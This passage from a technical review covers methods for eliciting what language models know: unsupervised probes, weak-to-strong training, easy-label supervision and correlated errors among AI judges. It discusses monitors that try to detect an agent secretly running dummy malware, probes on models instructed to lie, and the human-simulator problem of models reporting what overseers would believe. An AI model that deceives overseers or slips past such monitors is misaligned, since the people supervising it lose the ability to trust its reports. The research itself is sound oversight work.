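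The other test used sequences of ten shell commands that an AI agent wrote while doing a system administrator's task. In the malicious sequences, the agent also downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. The training sets contained 50%, 99% or 100% safe sequences. With 99% or 100%, only the easy-label probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It doesn't use this training set, so the skew can't affect it. The probe reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the eight-billion-parameter one. CCS had reached 0.75 on the smaller model with balanced data.

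Skew does not explain all of the poor results. A companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), reported that scores were already low with balanced data, partly because of prominent features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a probe that sorts by length would do little better than chance. The data could also make detection too easy, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones. A probe might therefore separate some of them by style.

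An AUROC of 0.87 would still mean a lot of work for anyone checking the alarms. Suppose the scores of safe and malicious sequences follow bell curves of equal width, and 100 of 10,000 sequences are malicious. A threshold that catches 80 of these would also flag about 2,240 safe sequences, or 28 false alarms for each attack caught. AUROC does not reflect this because it does not depend on how rare attacks are.

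The classical mixture theorems assume that both classes appear in the unlabelled data often enough for the learner to locate them. If 99% of the examples are safe, the malicious class may be too small to stand out. If all of them are safe, there is no second group to find, and labelling the safe examples does not reveal what malicious ones look like.

### Questions with no right answer

Some questions have no definite answer, and others are too hard for the model. A method that people can rely on should give such questions intermediate scores. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political value claims, for example that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. They used the 70-billion-parameter model and measured how much of the variation in the scores came from the maths problems:

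relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(mean of G − mean of P)²],

where G stands for the scores of the maths solutions and P for those of the political claims. The table works through three invented cases.

| Case | Correct and wrong maths solutions | Political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain only about politics | +1 and −1 | All 0 | 100% |
| Equally confident about both | +1 and −1 | Half +1, half −1 | 50% |
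| Mostly separates maths from politics | +1.5 and +0.5 | Half −0.5, half −1.5 | 10% |

Every correct maths solution scores higher than every wrong one in all three cases, so the AUROC on maths would always be 1. This measure cannot detect overconfidence about politics.

All the methods without true labels for the hard examples had a relative confidence below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on maths. CCS failed by learning to separate maths from politics, while bootstrapped prompting ranked the maths solutions well but classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. A probe trained with true labels for maths and a target of 0.5 for every political claim did well on both measures, so the model's activations contained enough information to tell the two kinds of question apart.

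The CCS loss rewards this overconfidence. If a probe gives both versions of a value claim a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0² + 0.5² = 0.25. If it gives one version 1 and the other 0, the loss is zero, whichever version it favours. Entropy minimization has the same effect. Both methods assume that every unlabelled example clearly belongs to one of the classes. Almost none of the face photographs that Oliver and colleagues described belong to any of the classes, so they also violate this assumption.

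Value claims are an imperfect stand-in for questions that are too hard for the model, because a hard research question has a right answer that the model doesn't know, while a value claim has no right answer. The value claims also looked so different from the other text that some methods could sort the two by source. That might be harder with a realistic mixture of easy and hard research questions.

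### Two attempted remedies

Canavan and colleagues also tried two ways to make the methods more robust. One was to combine 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least some track the truth. The probes were either random directions in the activations or the directions along which the paired activations varied most (PCA components).

Consensus weighting adds probes to the ensemble one at a time. A new probe gets a weight of +1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half the examples, and −1 otherwise. This stops probes that point in opposite directions from cancelling out, but it can favour a misleading feature. Suppose the ensemble already follows the professor's opinion. Because that opinion is unrelated to the truth, a new probe that tracks the truth agrees with the ensemble on about half the examples. Its sign is therefore nearly random, so the probes that track the truth tend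 to cancel each other out.

The alternative was to weight each probe by its AUROC on the labelled number comparisons. A probe that scores 0.9 there gets about 55 (e⁴) times the weight of one that scores 0.5. If one probe in an ensemble of 128 scores 0.9 and the others score 0.5, it has 30% of the total weight.

The other remedy was to train a single probe on two losses, the CCS loss on the hard examples and a supervised loss on the easy ones. This resembles classical semi-supervised learning, except that the labelled examples are easier than the unlabelled ones rather than a random sample of the same data. The hope was that the CCS loss would find concepts that matter in the hard data and the easy labels would exclude the irrelevant ones.

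The remedies sometimes did better than the other methods, but none was reliable. Ensembles of PCA probes avoided following political leaning on the PolitiFact statements but still followed toxicity on the news comments. A likely reason the easy labels did not help more is that the easy data contained no professors or politics. A probe that responds to both truth and a professor's opinion can compare numbers perfectly, so labels for number comparisons give no reason to reject it.

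Two smaller changes did not help either. The first, from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, groups similar activations and subtracts each group's average from its members. It did not noticeably improve CCS or PCA probes when the prompt mentioned the professor. The second rescaled the probes in an ensemble so that none dominated, which made accuracy worse.

### What the tests did not cover

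Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning methods or weak-to-strong training. They noted that the confidence losses in weak-to-strong training resemble the unsupervised methods they tested, which gives reason to suspect similar weaknesses but does not demonstrate them. They also left open whether richer consistency rules would help, and did not consider models that deliberately interfere with attempts to elicit what they know. For skewed data, they suggested assigning rough labels with a plain prompt, then resampling the examples to balance those labels. But if the rough labels followed political leaning, resampling would balance the data by political leaning rather than by the intended label.

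Liu and colleagues' work on atypical examples offers some evidence about skewed data in weak-to-strong training. The student's advantage over the teacher could disappear when the share of atypical examples differed between the teacher's training data and the data it labeled. When the shares match, their theory predicts a larger gain if the teacher and student represent the typical and atypical groups differently. Both groups occur within each class, so the work doesn't address imbalance between classes, such as a training set with hardly any malicious programs.

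Later in 2026, Wen and colleagues' AI agents found a CCS-based method that succeeded on chat preferences. This is consistent with the stress tests, because the method had weak labels to guide it and trained on each pair of replies in both orders, which made the two possible answers equally common. The researchers had also tried to remove misleading patterns from their datasets. In the coding data, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty and used solutions from many language models so that no single model's style would stand out. The agents still found a pattern when they grouped the solutions by the model that wrote them and checked which groups had more correct ones. Realistic data can therefore contain a usable but irrelevant feature even after researchers try to remove such features.

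### Silent failure

Canavan and colleagues could see these failures because they had kept the true labels for scoring. Someone using CCS on political statements without labels would see a low loss and confident, consistent answers. The division would even look meaningful, since the statements on each side would have something in common. The researchers call this silent failure. They give the example of searching for AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice, where an inadequate method might give no sign of a problem until it fails catastrophically.

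Trying several methods doesn't solve this. PCA ensembles were the exception on political statements, bootstrapped prompting on news comments, and the easy-label probe on shell commands. Without labels for the task itself, a user would not know which method to trust.

Checking a method on cases that people can grade may not reveal the problem either, as Jayabahu (2026) showed with a simple game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. A prompt gives a language model a secret digit, 0 or 1, and tells it to report the digit truthfully to an ally and lie about it to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes to read the true digit from the model's activations, using only conversations with allies. In these conversations, the true digit always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so the labels cannot distinguish the two.

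Jayabahu compared two such probes on Llama 3.1 8B under one version of the instructions. One had been trained on conversations with those instructions and the other on conversations with a different version. Both were 100% accurate on new conversations with allies, so that test did not distinguish them. On conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.986, while the other had an AUROC of 0.080 and so ranked the digits almost perfectly in reverse. In most of Jayabahu's experiments, adding labelled conversations with rivals produced probes with an AUROC of 1.000. But these probes also had about twice as many training examples, and they may just read a stored copy of the digit, since the prompt states it.

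The same difficulty affects training on easy tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that if generalization from easier tasks were predictable, nobody would need to grade the hard ones. But checking that an easier task is a valid substitute requires a better way to evaluate work on the hard task, which people lack.

A model can fail silently even when nobody has planted a distractor. *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* describes an informal test from April 2026, in which people who knew no Ancient Greek tried to get Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a textbook exercise correctly. The model filled in the right words but left some accents unchanged where the neighbouring words required different ones. It apparently knew the rules, because it got all the accents right when it translated an English version of the passage back into Greek.

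The challenge drew just over 20 entries, and none that used Opus 4.6 succeeded. Most entrants asked the model to check its own work, or to produce many attempts and choose the best. The organiser had the impression that these strategies did worse on average than the plain prompt, because the model rarely identified accents as something to check. Opus 4.7, released about a week after the challenge began, solved the exercise in one attempt when it could reason first. The organiser had earlier tried Opus 4.7 with reasoning switched off by mistake, and recognised that its answer was wrong only because they knew the correct accents.

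## Experiments that add a few trusted labels

People supervising a strong model will often reliably know the right answers for at least part of the task, as the organiser of the Ancient Greek challenge did. The examples they can label determine how much of the classical guarantee this knowledge restores. With correct labels on a random sample of the real task, they can rule out wrong rules and measure the result's accuracy, but with correct labels only on easy examples, they can do this only for easy examples.

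### Labels on easy examples only

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on questions that people find easy and tested them on harder ones. They rated difficulty by school grade, number of reasoning steps and other measures. Their score was

supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained),

where each term is accuracy on the hard questions after training on easy labels, hard labels or none. If a model scores 50% untrained, 58% after easy labels and 60% after hard ones, it has recovered 80% of the gap. PGR would start from a weaker teacher's accuracy instead.

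With eight or ten easy examples in its prompt, Llama 2 70B recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on four datasets. That few examples can hardly teach college science, so they must mostly have elicited what the model already knew. The examples helped less when they were further in difficulty from the test questions. On college science and mathematics questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

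Labels for easy questions were sometimes a better use of money than labels for hard ones. When Hase and colleagues assumed that hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, spending the same amount on easy labels gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. Easy labels with 10% errors also did better than hard labels with 20% errors. But all the hard questions had known answers, and the models might have seen some of them in pretraining.

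Results in chess were less encouraging. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained models on up to 50,000 puzzles with difficulty ratings below a cut-off, which they varied from 800 to 1,300 points. The ratings are based on how often human players solve each puzzle. Training raised average accuracy over all puzzles, often including accuracy on those rated 1,500 or higher. But on puzzles rated above 2,000, the models did about as well as before training or slightly worse. On language tasks, the researchers varied only the difficulty of the training examples, keeping their number fixed and all labels correct. Including harder examples generally raised accuracy, although large models often did well when trained on easy ones.

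Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, challenged the optimistic results. They estimated how hard questions are for models, using the recorded answers of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks. Their formula gives the chance of a correct answer as

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A model with an ability of 1 therefore has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 3. They sorted each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group and tested them on the others. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest group did well on neighbouring groups but poorly on the harder half. When the training and test questions differed greatly in difficulty, training sometimes made models worse.

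The two studies disagree partly because they define "hard" differently. Kordi and colleagues found that human ratings of difficulty had little relation to what models find difficult, so the "hard" questions in earlier work included many that were easy for models. Human difficulty is the relevant measure for supervision because it determines which labels people can supply. But work at the limit of a superhuman model's ability would be hard for both people and the model. The newer study also compared each result with an untrained model rather than one trained on hard labels. On one benchmark, training on any difficulty group made almost no difference, so there was little improvement for easy labels to recover.

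The training method matters too. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on problems about small graphs and tested them on larger ones. Every method except plain fine-tuning improved accuracy on the harder problems.

### Why easy labels are not noisy labels

Burns and colleagues pointed out that easy-to-hard generalization is a case of covariate shift. The inputs change between training and use, but the correct answer to each input stays the same and the training labels are right. A weaker teacher, by contrast, gets some of the labels wrong.

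Suppose a chess model could learn either "play the best move" or "give check whenever possible", and the two rules agree on every easy puzzle. Correct labels for the easy puzzles fit both rules, so they give the model no reason to prefer one. If a teacher who gives check too often also labels the hard puzzles, the teacher's mistakes favour the second rule. Methods that find and remove bad labels could help with those mistakes, but not with the easy puzzles, because the labels there are already correct.

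The usual correction for covariate shift gives more weight to the kinds of input that are rarer in the training data than in the real task. If hard puzzles make up 20% of the real task but only 5% of the labelled puzzles, each labelled hard puzzle should count four times. If none of the labelled puzzles are hard, weighting can't correct the mismatch, and the model's behaviour on hard puzzles depends on which rule it learns more readily.

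### A few expensive labels beside many cheap ones

Another option is to buy a few reliable labels for the real task, including some for hard examples, and add cheap unreliable ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studies how to divide a budget between the two. In its main method, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trains first on labels from a half-billion-parameter model and then on a separate set of correct labels. Each stage stops when performance on held-out labels of the same kind stops improving, and these held-out labels also count towards the budget.

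They priced a correct label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10. These prices are fictitious, since the labels they had in mind would cost far more. The table gives the best mix of the two at each budget, with label counts calculated from the reported proportions.

| Budget | Weak labels | Correct labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 170 | 0 | 60% |
| $65 | 650 | 0 | 70% |
| $257 | about 1,220 | about 135 | 77% |
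| $1,025 | about 420 | about 980 | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0 | 4,097 | 87% |

With a budget of $257, nine in ten labels are weak. Weak labels cost $0.10 each and the rest cost $1, so a set of n labels costs 0.9n × $0.10 + 0.1n × $1 = $0.19n. The budget therefore buys about 1,350 labels, with roughly half the money spent on each kind.

Mallen and Belrose distinguish three regimes, depending on the labeling budget. When the budget is very small, it is best to buy weak labels, because a handful of correct ones is not enough to train on. When it is large, correct labels alone work best. In between, weak labels improve the model until more of them add little, after which correct labels improve it more per dollar.

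One refinement, putting two weakly labelled examples in each prompt, raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at a budget of $65. At $257, using the correct labels for examples where the model was least certain after the weak stage gave 79% instead of 77%, a difference within the noise. This selection would also miss examples where weak training had made the model confidently wrong.

Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On a broad exam benchmark, 256 or even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what the 8-billion-parameter model knew, but they brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten correct labels.

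This design restores much of the classical guarantee because the correct labels come from the same tasks as the rest of the data. Holding back 135 of them for testing would be enough to measure an accuracy of 77% to within about seven percentage points. Getting such labels requires a person who can correctly label a random sample of the real tasks, however difficult. The prices leave out the 8,000 correct labels used to train the weak model, more than the largest budget in the table could buy. The researchers also picked the best mix by its test accuracy, which a buyer would not know in advance.

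### Learning when to believe the teacher

A system can also use correct labels from one task to learn which labels to trust on another. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published in November 2025, Lang and colleagues had the strong model answer questions from ARC, a set of school science questions with known answers. They then trained it to predict whether its answer to a question would be right. On the new task, the method uses the strong model's answer as the training label if this prediction exceeds 0.8. Otherwise it uses the teacher's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

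The table gives PGR for a 14-billion-parameter student with a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher. In the fourth column, the student learned to predict whether its own answers were correct, but the method never used those predictions.

| Dataset | Plain training | Confidence loss | Predictions unused | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
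| CosmosQA (common sense) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The full method did best, but on SciQ and BoolQ, training without any selection achieved most of the same gain over plain training. Some of the benefit may therefore come from extra training with true labels from a related task.

The predictions also transferred unevenly. Predictions trained on ARC separated questions the model could answer from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ, but only 0.48 on school mathematics, slightly worse than guessing. Training on mathematics itself raised the mathematics score only to 0.69. The method would be least reliable for choosing between student and teacher on unfamiliar, difficult questions, where the choice matters most.

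*Trust Functions* (2026) assesses the teacher instead of the student. A small network, trained on a dataset with true labels, uses the teacher's internal activations at the end of an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The student then trains only on the answers with the highest estimates. The true labels came from different datasets than the student's training questions for general knowledge and mathematics, and from other puzzles in the same collection for chess. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

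| Task and student | Teacher | Untrained student | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, Qwen3 14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess, OLMo 2 13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Trusted labels worked nearly as well as true ones in most of the tests, and sometimes better. But random weak labels often came close too. On general knowledge, random weak labels gave a PGR of 0.97, and even the untrained student would score 0.78 because it was so much better than its teacher.

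In chess, the Qwen student reached higher accuracy with selected weak labels than with true ones. Most of the gain came from which puzzles the method selected. Replacing the teacher's moves on those puzzles with the official answers changed fewer than 5% of the labels and lowered accuracy from 44.1% to 43.6%. A chess engine rated many of the teacher's supposedly wrong moves as better than the official ones.

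The selected puzzles were also easier than average, so filtering for trustworthy labels can replace the problem of wrong labels with that of generalizing from easy examples to hard ones. The estimates became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

Labels from the target task can turn the estimates into a guarantee. If someone checks n of the answers above a fixed trust threshold, the true error rate among such answers is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

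observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

To show with 95% confidence that at most 10% of the trusted answers are wrong, a person would have to check about 150 of them and find no errors. In the experiment, a threshold chosen with this formula kept 16% of the answers. At that rate, the person would have to draw more than 900 answers at random to get 150 trusted ones.

### Labels that cannot expose a human simulator

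The main objection to all these designs arises because they need people who know the right answers to some examples. In the vault that Christiano and colleagues imagined, a direct translator and a human simulator agree on every scene that people understand, so no number of labels on those scenes can distinguish them. Canavan and colleagues tried combining the easy labels with a consistency loss, but this does not solve the problem when both reporters are consistent.

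The experiments above also don't show which reporter the training produced. Some expert worked out the answers to even the hardest benchmark questions, so a model that predicts what a well-informed expert would say gets full marks.

One reply is to make some tasks artificially hard for the labeller. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then record what really happened. In a related design called sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model on questions that experts can check. Both produce correct labels for cases where an ordinary observer would be wrong. The table shows why Christiano and colleagues thought this would not be enough.

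| What happened to the diamond | Simulator of an ordinary observer | Simulator of the best-informed people | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Still there" | "Still there" | "Still there" |
| A person stole it with a trick that people know | "Still there" | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| The AI stole it using physics that nobody knows | "Still there" | "Still there" | "Gone" |

People can label the first two rows. The second row rules out a simulator of an ordinary observer, but not a simulator of an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. Giving people AI assistants would let them label more, but the simulator could then reproduce their improved understanding. This would close the gap between the simulator's answers and what the AI knows only if assisted people can learn everything relevant that the AI knows. Christiano and colleagues doubted that they can, since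 training a network to predict something may take much less computation than explaining it to people.

Delayed outcomes can also provide labels. The owners could open the vault a week later and have a jeweller examine the diamond. A reporter that predicted only what people would believe from the camera footage would then be wrong whenever the jeweller detected a fake. However, these labels reward predicting the jeweller's verdict, so a fake that fooled the jeweller would still count as a diamond. Some outcomes also take too long to appear. A program flaw that causes a failure once in 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of causing none in 1,000 runs. If the harm is irreversible, the label would arrive too late to prevent it.

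Formal checks avoid both the delay and the limits of the observer's understanding. A reporter that simulates people's opinions of proofs would make mistakes that a proof checker can detect. Formal checks are the best available source of labels for the property they check, but a model might learn to judge formal proofs accurately and still predict human opinion about research plans. *MetaLint* (2025) gives some evidence of transfer between more similar tasks. It trained models to find violations of simple coding rules that a program can detect, then tested them on hand-picked examples of harder rules. Training on preferred and rejected answers clearly improved detection. People could still judge the harder examples, so the test did not distinguish learning the truth from predicting informed human opinion.

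The remaining reply is that training may favour the direct translator because it is simpler. The model already represents what happened, so reporting it might take less machinery than working out what a person would believe. Hase and colleagues explained their results similarly, suggesting that easy examples encourage a model to answer from a general representation of truth. Harris and colleagues point to evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first, but note that this tendency can also favour errors, since "agree with the user" is a simple rule too.

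Their experiment on one-digit sums shows that simplicity alone may not be enough to make a model honest. The reward for rejecting a wrong sum was 1, and the reward for accepting it varied between 0.5 and 1.5, so honesty earned a higher reward in part of the training data. The model could easily have known the right answer. Even so, plain training did not reduce false agreement, and describing the evaluator in the prompts still failed in three of nine runs.

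For a superhuman model, the human simulator might be simpler than the translator. The translator has to connect everything relevant in the model's understanding to human concepts, which may become harder as that understanding grows, while the human reasoning that the simulator has to imitate stays about as complicated. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the model's internal state, in the hope of excluding simulators that ignore it. But a simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible from the footage, and then answer as if that one were true.

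## Measurements of shared errors, and what agreement between models certifies

When people cannot label the hard cases, they can still check whether a second model agrees with the first. A classical theorem shows that the models' rate of disagreement bounds their error if the two err independently.

### How disagreement can limit error

Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, proved the theorem in 2001 for pairs of classifiers that each read a different description of an example, as in co-training. If the descriptions have nothing in common beyond what the true class implies, the classifiers can agree often on every class only if both are tracking the class. When there are enough unlabelled data to ignore sampling error, a classifier's error on each class satisfies

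error ≤ d / (1 − 2d),

where d is how often it disagrees when the other classifier predicts that class. Disagreement of 2% limits the error to 2.1%, and disagreement of 18% limits it to 28%.

The two descriptions must be independent once the class is known. The theorem also requires randomly drawn unlabelled examples, and more complicated rules require more of them. With two classes and rules that each take 100 bits to write down, about 28,600 examples per predicted class keep the measured d within five percentage points of its true value, with 95% confidence. The true d must also be below one half for every class, so the measured d must be below one half by a margin that allows for sampling error. This condition excludes a pair of classifiers that always answer "yes", because they agree perfectly but never predict "no".

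Even then, it takes a few true labels to show which class is which. Dasgupta and colleagues wrote that the independence assumption is at best approximately true in practice.

Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the questions. If they make the same errors, they never disagree, but both are wrong on 10%. The table adds two cases in between. Its last column shows the error rate e inferred from the disagreement rate d by solving d = 2e(1 − e), which assumes independent errors and equal accuracy.

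| Correlation between errors | Models disagree | Both wrong | Wrong when they agree | Inferred error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 1% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 10.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| 0.8 | 3.6% | 8.2% | 8.5% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The more errors two models share, the more accurate their agreement makes them seem. Even then, at least one model must be wrong whenever they disagree, so if they disagree on a fraction d of inputs, their error rates average at least d/2. But unless their errors are independent, agreement sets no upper limit on those rates.

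### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice exam question wrong. It uses recorded answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. On the smaller leaderboard, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the larger one, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

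Pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Two models from different companies with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, so using models from separate vendors does not guarantee different answers.

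Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer when each model's answer is sampled from its probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies as these two. Two fully confident models that are each 90% accurate and disagree on 10.8% of yes-or-no questions have a similarity of (0.892 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.4.

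They applied this to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

More recent models also share many errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. Choosing models from different families made little difference on MMLU-Pro, where the correlation was 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them.

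Chen then gave mathematics problems from MATH-500 to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2%. Seventeen problems is a small count, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure.

Models' errors can be correlated even when the models share no flaw. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But if an event happens that sensible forecasters gave a 10% chance, they all err in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that how much agreement counts as excessive depends on the baseline for independence and on the choice of models and questions.

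The cause of shared errors matters for explaining why models agree, but less for deciding whether to trust their agreement. The disagreement bound assumes that the models' answers are independent given the true answer alone. Models that fail together only because some questions are hard violate that assumption just as much as models that learned the same misconception.

### Second opinions, panels and judges

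In co-training, two language models that make the same mistakes would train each other on those mistakes as pseudo-labels, and their growing agreement would look like success.

Weak-to-strong training also seems to work less well when the student resembles the teacher. Goel and colleagues trained students with the confidence loss on 15 language tasks, using 12 pairs of models. Students gained less on tasks where they had resembled their teachers more before training, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation fell to −0.35 after controlling for differences in accuracy between student and teacher.

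In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the teachers averaged 79.2% accuracy and the students 75.1% before training. Students trained on the teachers' labels reached 82.5%, compared with 86.3% for students trained on true labels. They also correctly answered 42% of the test questions that the teacher got right and the model trained on true labels got wrong. Goel and colleagues took this as evidence that the teacher passes on knowledge as well as eliciting what the student already knows, although some of these answers could be right by luck, because chance differences between training runs also change answers. If the teacher does pass on knowledge, then the accuracy of a student trained on true labels, which PGR usually treats as the ceiling, is not a true maximum.

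Panels of models gain little from extra members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. With n judges and an average error correlation of r, the number of effective votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if they were independent.

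Some of the "errors" in this test are differences of opinion, since people also disagreed about many of the sentences. But Kohli also found two effective votes on a test of choosing the better chat reply, where the panel was 93% accurate.

Pairwise correlations can also fail to show how often all the models in a panel are wrong together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and no two have correlated errors. They might never all be wrong on the same question, or they might all be wrong on a quarter of the questions. Chen points out that the rate at which all the models fail together limits the accuracy of any method that selects one of their answers, including voting. Measuring that rate requires questions with known answers.

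Choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p and q and their errors have correlation r, both accept one at the rate

pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

With p and q both 20%, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts this rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the model from another family is slightly less accurate, with q at 25%, the rate is 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit.

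Gorbett and colleagues found this pattern across 15 open models from five families. They read the models' verdicts with probes trained on true labels. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs within a family, but the rate of shared false acceptance was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another type, the rate was higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Reading activations instead of written answers reduced shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers.

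A judge that shares a model's mistakes will mark them as correct. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B grade answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, compared with 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores, even after controlling for accuracy. Using a different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models, including models from different vendors.

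Asking the same model repeatedly can be even less informative. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of the runs, at least 80% of its answers agreed. Its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those runs, only slightly below its overall error rate of 52%. At the same level of agreement, the most common answer from a smaller model that reasoned before answering was wrong in 28% of runs. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and answered without a prompt to reason, so these error rates may not apply to current models.

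### Choosing settings without true labels

Real users usually lack the labels that experiments in this field use to choose between training methods, so they may be tempted to choose by agreement between models instead. To examine how much the choice affects classical results, Oliver and colleagues gave every method 1,000 rounds of tuning, including a baseline that ignored the unlabelled images. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, one consistency method reduced the error from the baseline's 20.3% to 16.4%. The method's original paper had reported a larger drop, from 34.9% to 12.4%, partly because its baseline was much weaker.

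The best semi-supervised method reached 13.1% error. A model pretrained on another labelled image collection and then fine-tuned on the same 4,000 labels reached 12.1% without using any unlabelled images. Today's language models start from far broader pretraining, so it matters even more to compare label-free methods with fine-tuning a pretrained model.

Small labelled sets also make it hard to rank methods. By a standard bound, it takes about 18,400 labels to measure an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, and many of the methods differed by about a point or less. Oliver and colleagues checked this on images of house numbers, using validation sets of 100 images for models trained on 1,000 labels. They could not reliably tell the methods apart, even when they compared them on the same images.

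A few labels can still improve a single method. *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) found that tuning on a limited number of labels raised test performance on all four of its datasets. Bad settings can lower performance by many points, and a small sample can reveal a difference that large.

Weak-to-strong and label-free experiments use true labels for many of the same decisions.

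| Decision | How experiments used true labels | What a user without them could try |
|---|---|---|
| When to stop training | Burns and colleagues located the best moment, and Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the problems | Agreement with the teacher on held-out examples, or watching for a sudden jump in self-agreement |
| Which side of a probe means "true" | Canavan and colleagues chose the side that scored better | A teacher's labels, or a logical check on joint statements |
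| Which layer to probe | Canavan and colleagues used accuracy on ordinary maths problems | Labels from another task |
| Which method or settings to use | Wen and colleagues' AI agents received a PGR after each submission | Settings that worked on tasks people can grade |
| How common each answer is | Designers balanced the datasets | An estimate from the teacher, with its biases |

None of the substitutes is equivalent. Stopping training based on the teacher's labels captures only part of the available gain, and borrowing settings from another task means assuming that the two tasks are alike.

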